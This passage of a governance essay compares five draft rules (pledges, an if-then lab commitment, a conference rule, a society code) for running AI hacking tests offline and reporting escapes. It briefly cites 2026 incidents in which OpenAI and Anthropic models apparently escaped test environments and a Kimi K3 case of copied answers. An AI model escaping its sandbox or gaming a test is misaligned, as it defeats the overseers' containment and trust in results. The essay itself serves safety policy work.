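> I will keep the promise above once 200 people who run such tests, from at least 20 institutions, have made it. The organisers will keep my name private until then, and will delete it if the promise has not reached both numbers by 31 December.

Requiring 20 institutions prevents one large company from filling the list. But this draft also lets people keep testing online while they wait for the condition to be met. That delay isn't worthwhile, because offline testing makes a laboratory safer even if no other laboratory does it. The condition makes more sense for reporting, because the first to report an escape will look careless compared with everyone who stays silent. A better version would require offline testing immediately and make only the reporting clause conditional.

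An if-then commitment would suit the head of a laboratory:

> Before we let a new model act on its own in any experiment, we will run ExploitGym on it offline. If it turns at least 90 of the 898 flaws into working attacks, we will keep all our experiments with it offline until outside testers have tried to break out of our test environment and failed.

This draft covers more than hacking tests, because a model that is good at hacking could break out during an experiment on something else. It also exempts weaker models, which should appeal to researchers who think the danger is exaggerated. Its main problem is that nearly every new model will eventually exceed the threshold, and the commitment will then be, in effect, an unconditional rule.

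The laboratory would also need outside testers. Britain's AI Security Institute is an obvious candidate to test the companies, and bdnews24's *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that the US government had just stopped blocking American laboratories from giving the institute early access to models. The institute couldn't visit every university group that runs a hacking test, so universities would have to check each other.

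A conference could adopt a rule:

> Authors who report a test of a model's ability to hack must state whether the test was offline and give the ethics reviewers the network logs. We will reject the paper if the authors concealed an escape, or if the test began after 1 March and was online without prior written approval from a qualified person outside the project.

Conference organisers can adopt this rule without collecting signatures, so the difficulty of getting people to agree to every clause and their fear of signing alone don't matter much. But authors who never agreed to the rule may resent it, and organisers would find it easier to introduce if many of the people who run such tests had already signed a pledge. The rule covers only work that someone wants to publish. Authors could also take a rejected paper to another conference, so the main machine learning and security conferences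 would need to act together, as medical journals did when they required trial registration.

A professional society such as the ACM could put the duty in its code:

> Members who run or approve a test of a model's ability to hack must keep the test offline, unless a qualified person outside the project has approved the connection in writing. They must report any escape to the society within 30 days. The society may suspend or expel members who break this rule.

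A professional society's code would reach company engineers who never publish and the managers who approve their tests. An engineer could also cite the code when refusing to run an unsafe test, which is easier than refusing on private conviction alone. But the ACM did not replace its 1992 code until 2018, so technical details should go in separate guidance that the society can change quickly. An engineer whose employer forbids disclosure might also have to choose between the employer and the society, and most would choose the employer.

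| | Personal pledge | Conditional pledge | If-then commitment | Conference rule | Society code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Each signatory | Each signatory | The laboratory | Authors | Members, including managers |
| What do they do? | Test hacking offline; publish exceptions and escapes | The same | Measure hacking ability; keep strong models offline | Test hacking offline or get approval; hand over logs | Test hacking offline or get approval; report escapes |
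| When does it apply? | From 1 March | After 200 people from 20 institutions sign | When a model reaches 90 of 898 | To tests begun after 1 March | Once the society adopts it |
| How does anyone check? | Published accounts; colleagues' knowledge | The same | Test scores; the outside testers' findings | Network logs | Complaints and investigations |
| What follows a breach? | Embarrassment, if anyone finds out | The same | Embarrassment, if anyone finds out | Rejection of the paper | Suspension or expulsion |
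| Who could enforce it? | Nobody formally | Nobody formally | A funder or university that made it a condition | The programme committee | The society's ethics committee |

The conference rule is the easiest of the five to enforce, since the organisers already have reviewers and can withhold something authors want. The if-then commitment could become as strong if a public funder attached it to grants, as the NIH did with its guidelines on recombinant DNA. None of the drafts gives anyone much power over a company that tests its own models and publishes nothing. The society code comes closest, but it covers only staff who are members.

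The incidents of 2026 are a rough test of the wording. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could have signed the personal pledge in good faith and still had the same accidents, because OpenAI's models got out through an unknown software flaw and Anthropic's through a connection left open by mistake. The if-then draft might have done better, because outside testers would have tried to get out before the model did. In the Kimi K3 case, the copied answers don't seem to have damaged anyone else's systems, so the developers could easily have treated the episode as a spoiled test. The personal pledge would still have required a signatory to publish an account of it.

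All five drafts would therefore be better if they also required someone from outside the project to try to reach the internet from the test machine before each test. This check would probably have caught the mistake in Anthropic's case, though perhaps not the unknown flaw in OpenAI's. However, some people would refuse to sign because of the extra clause.
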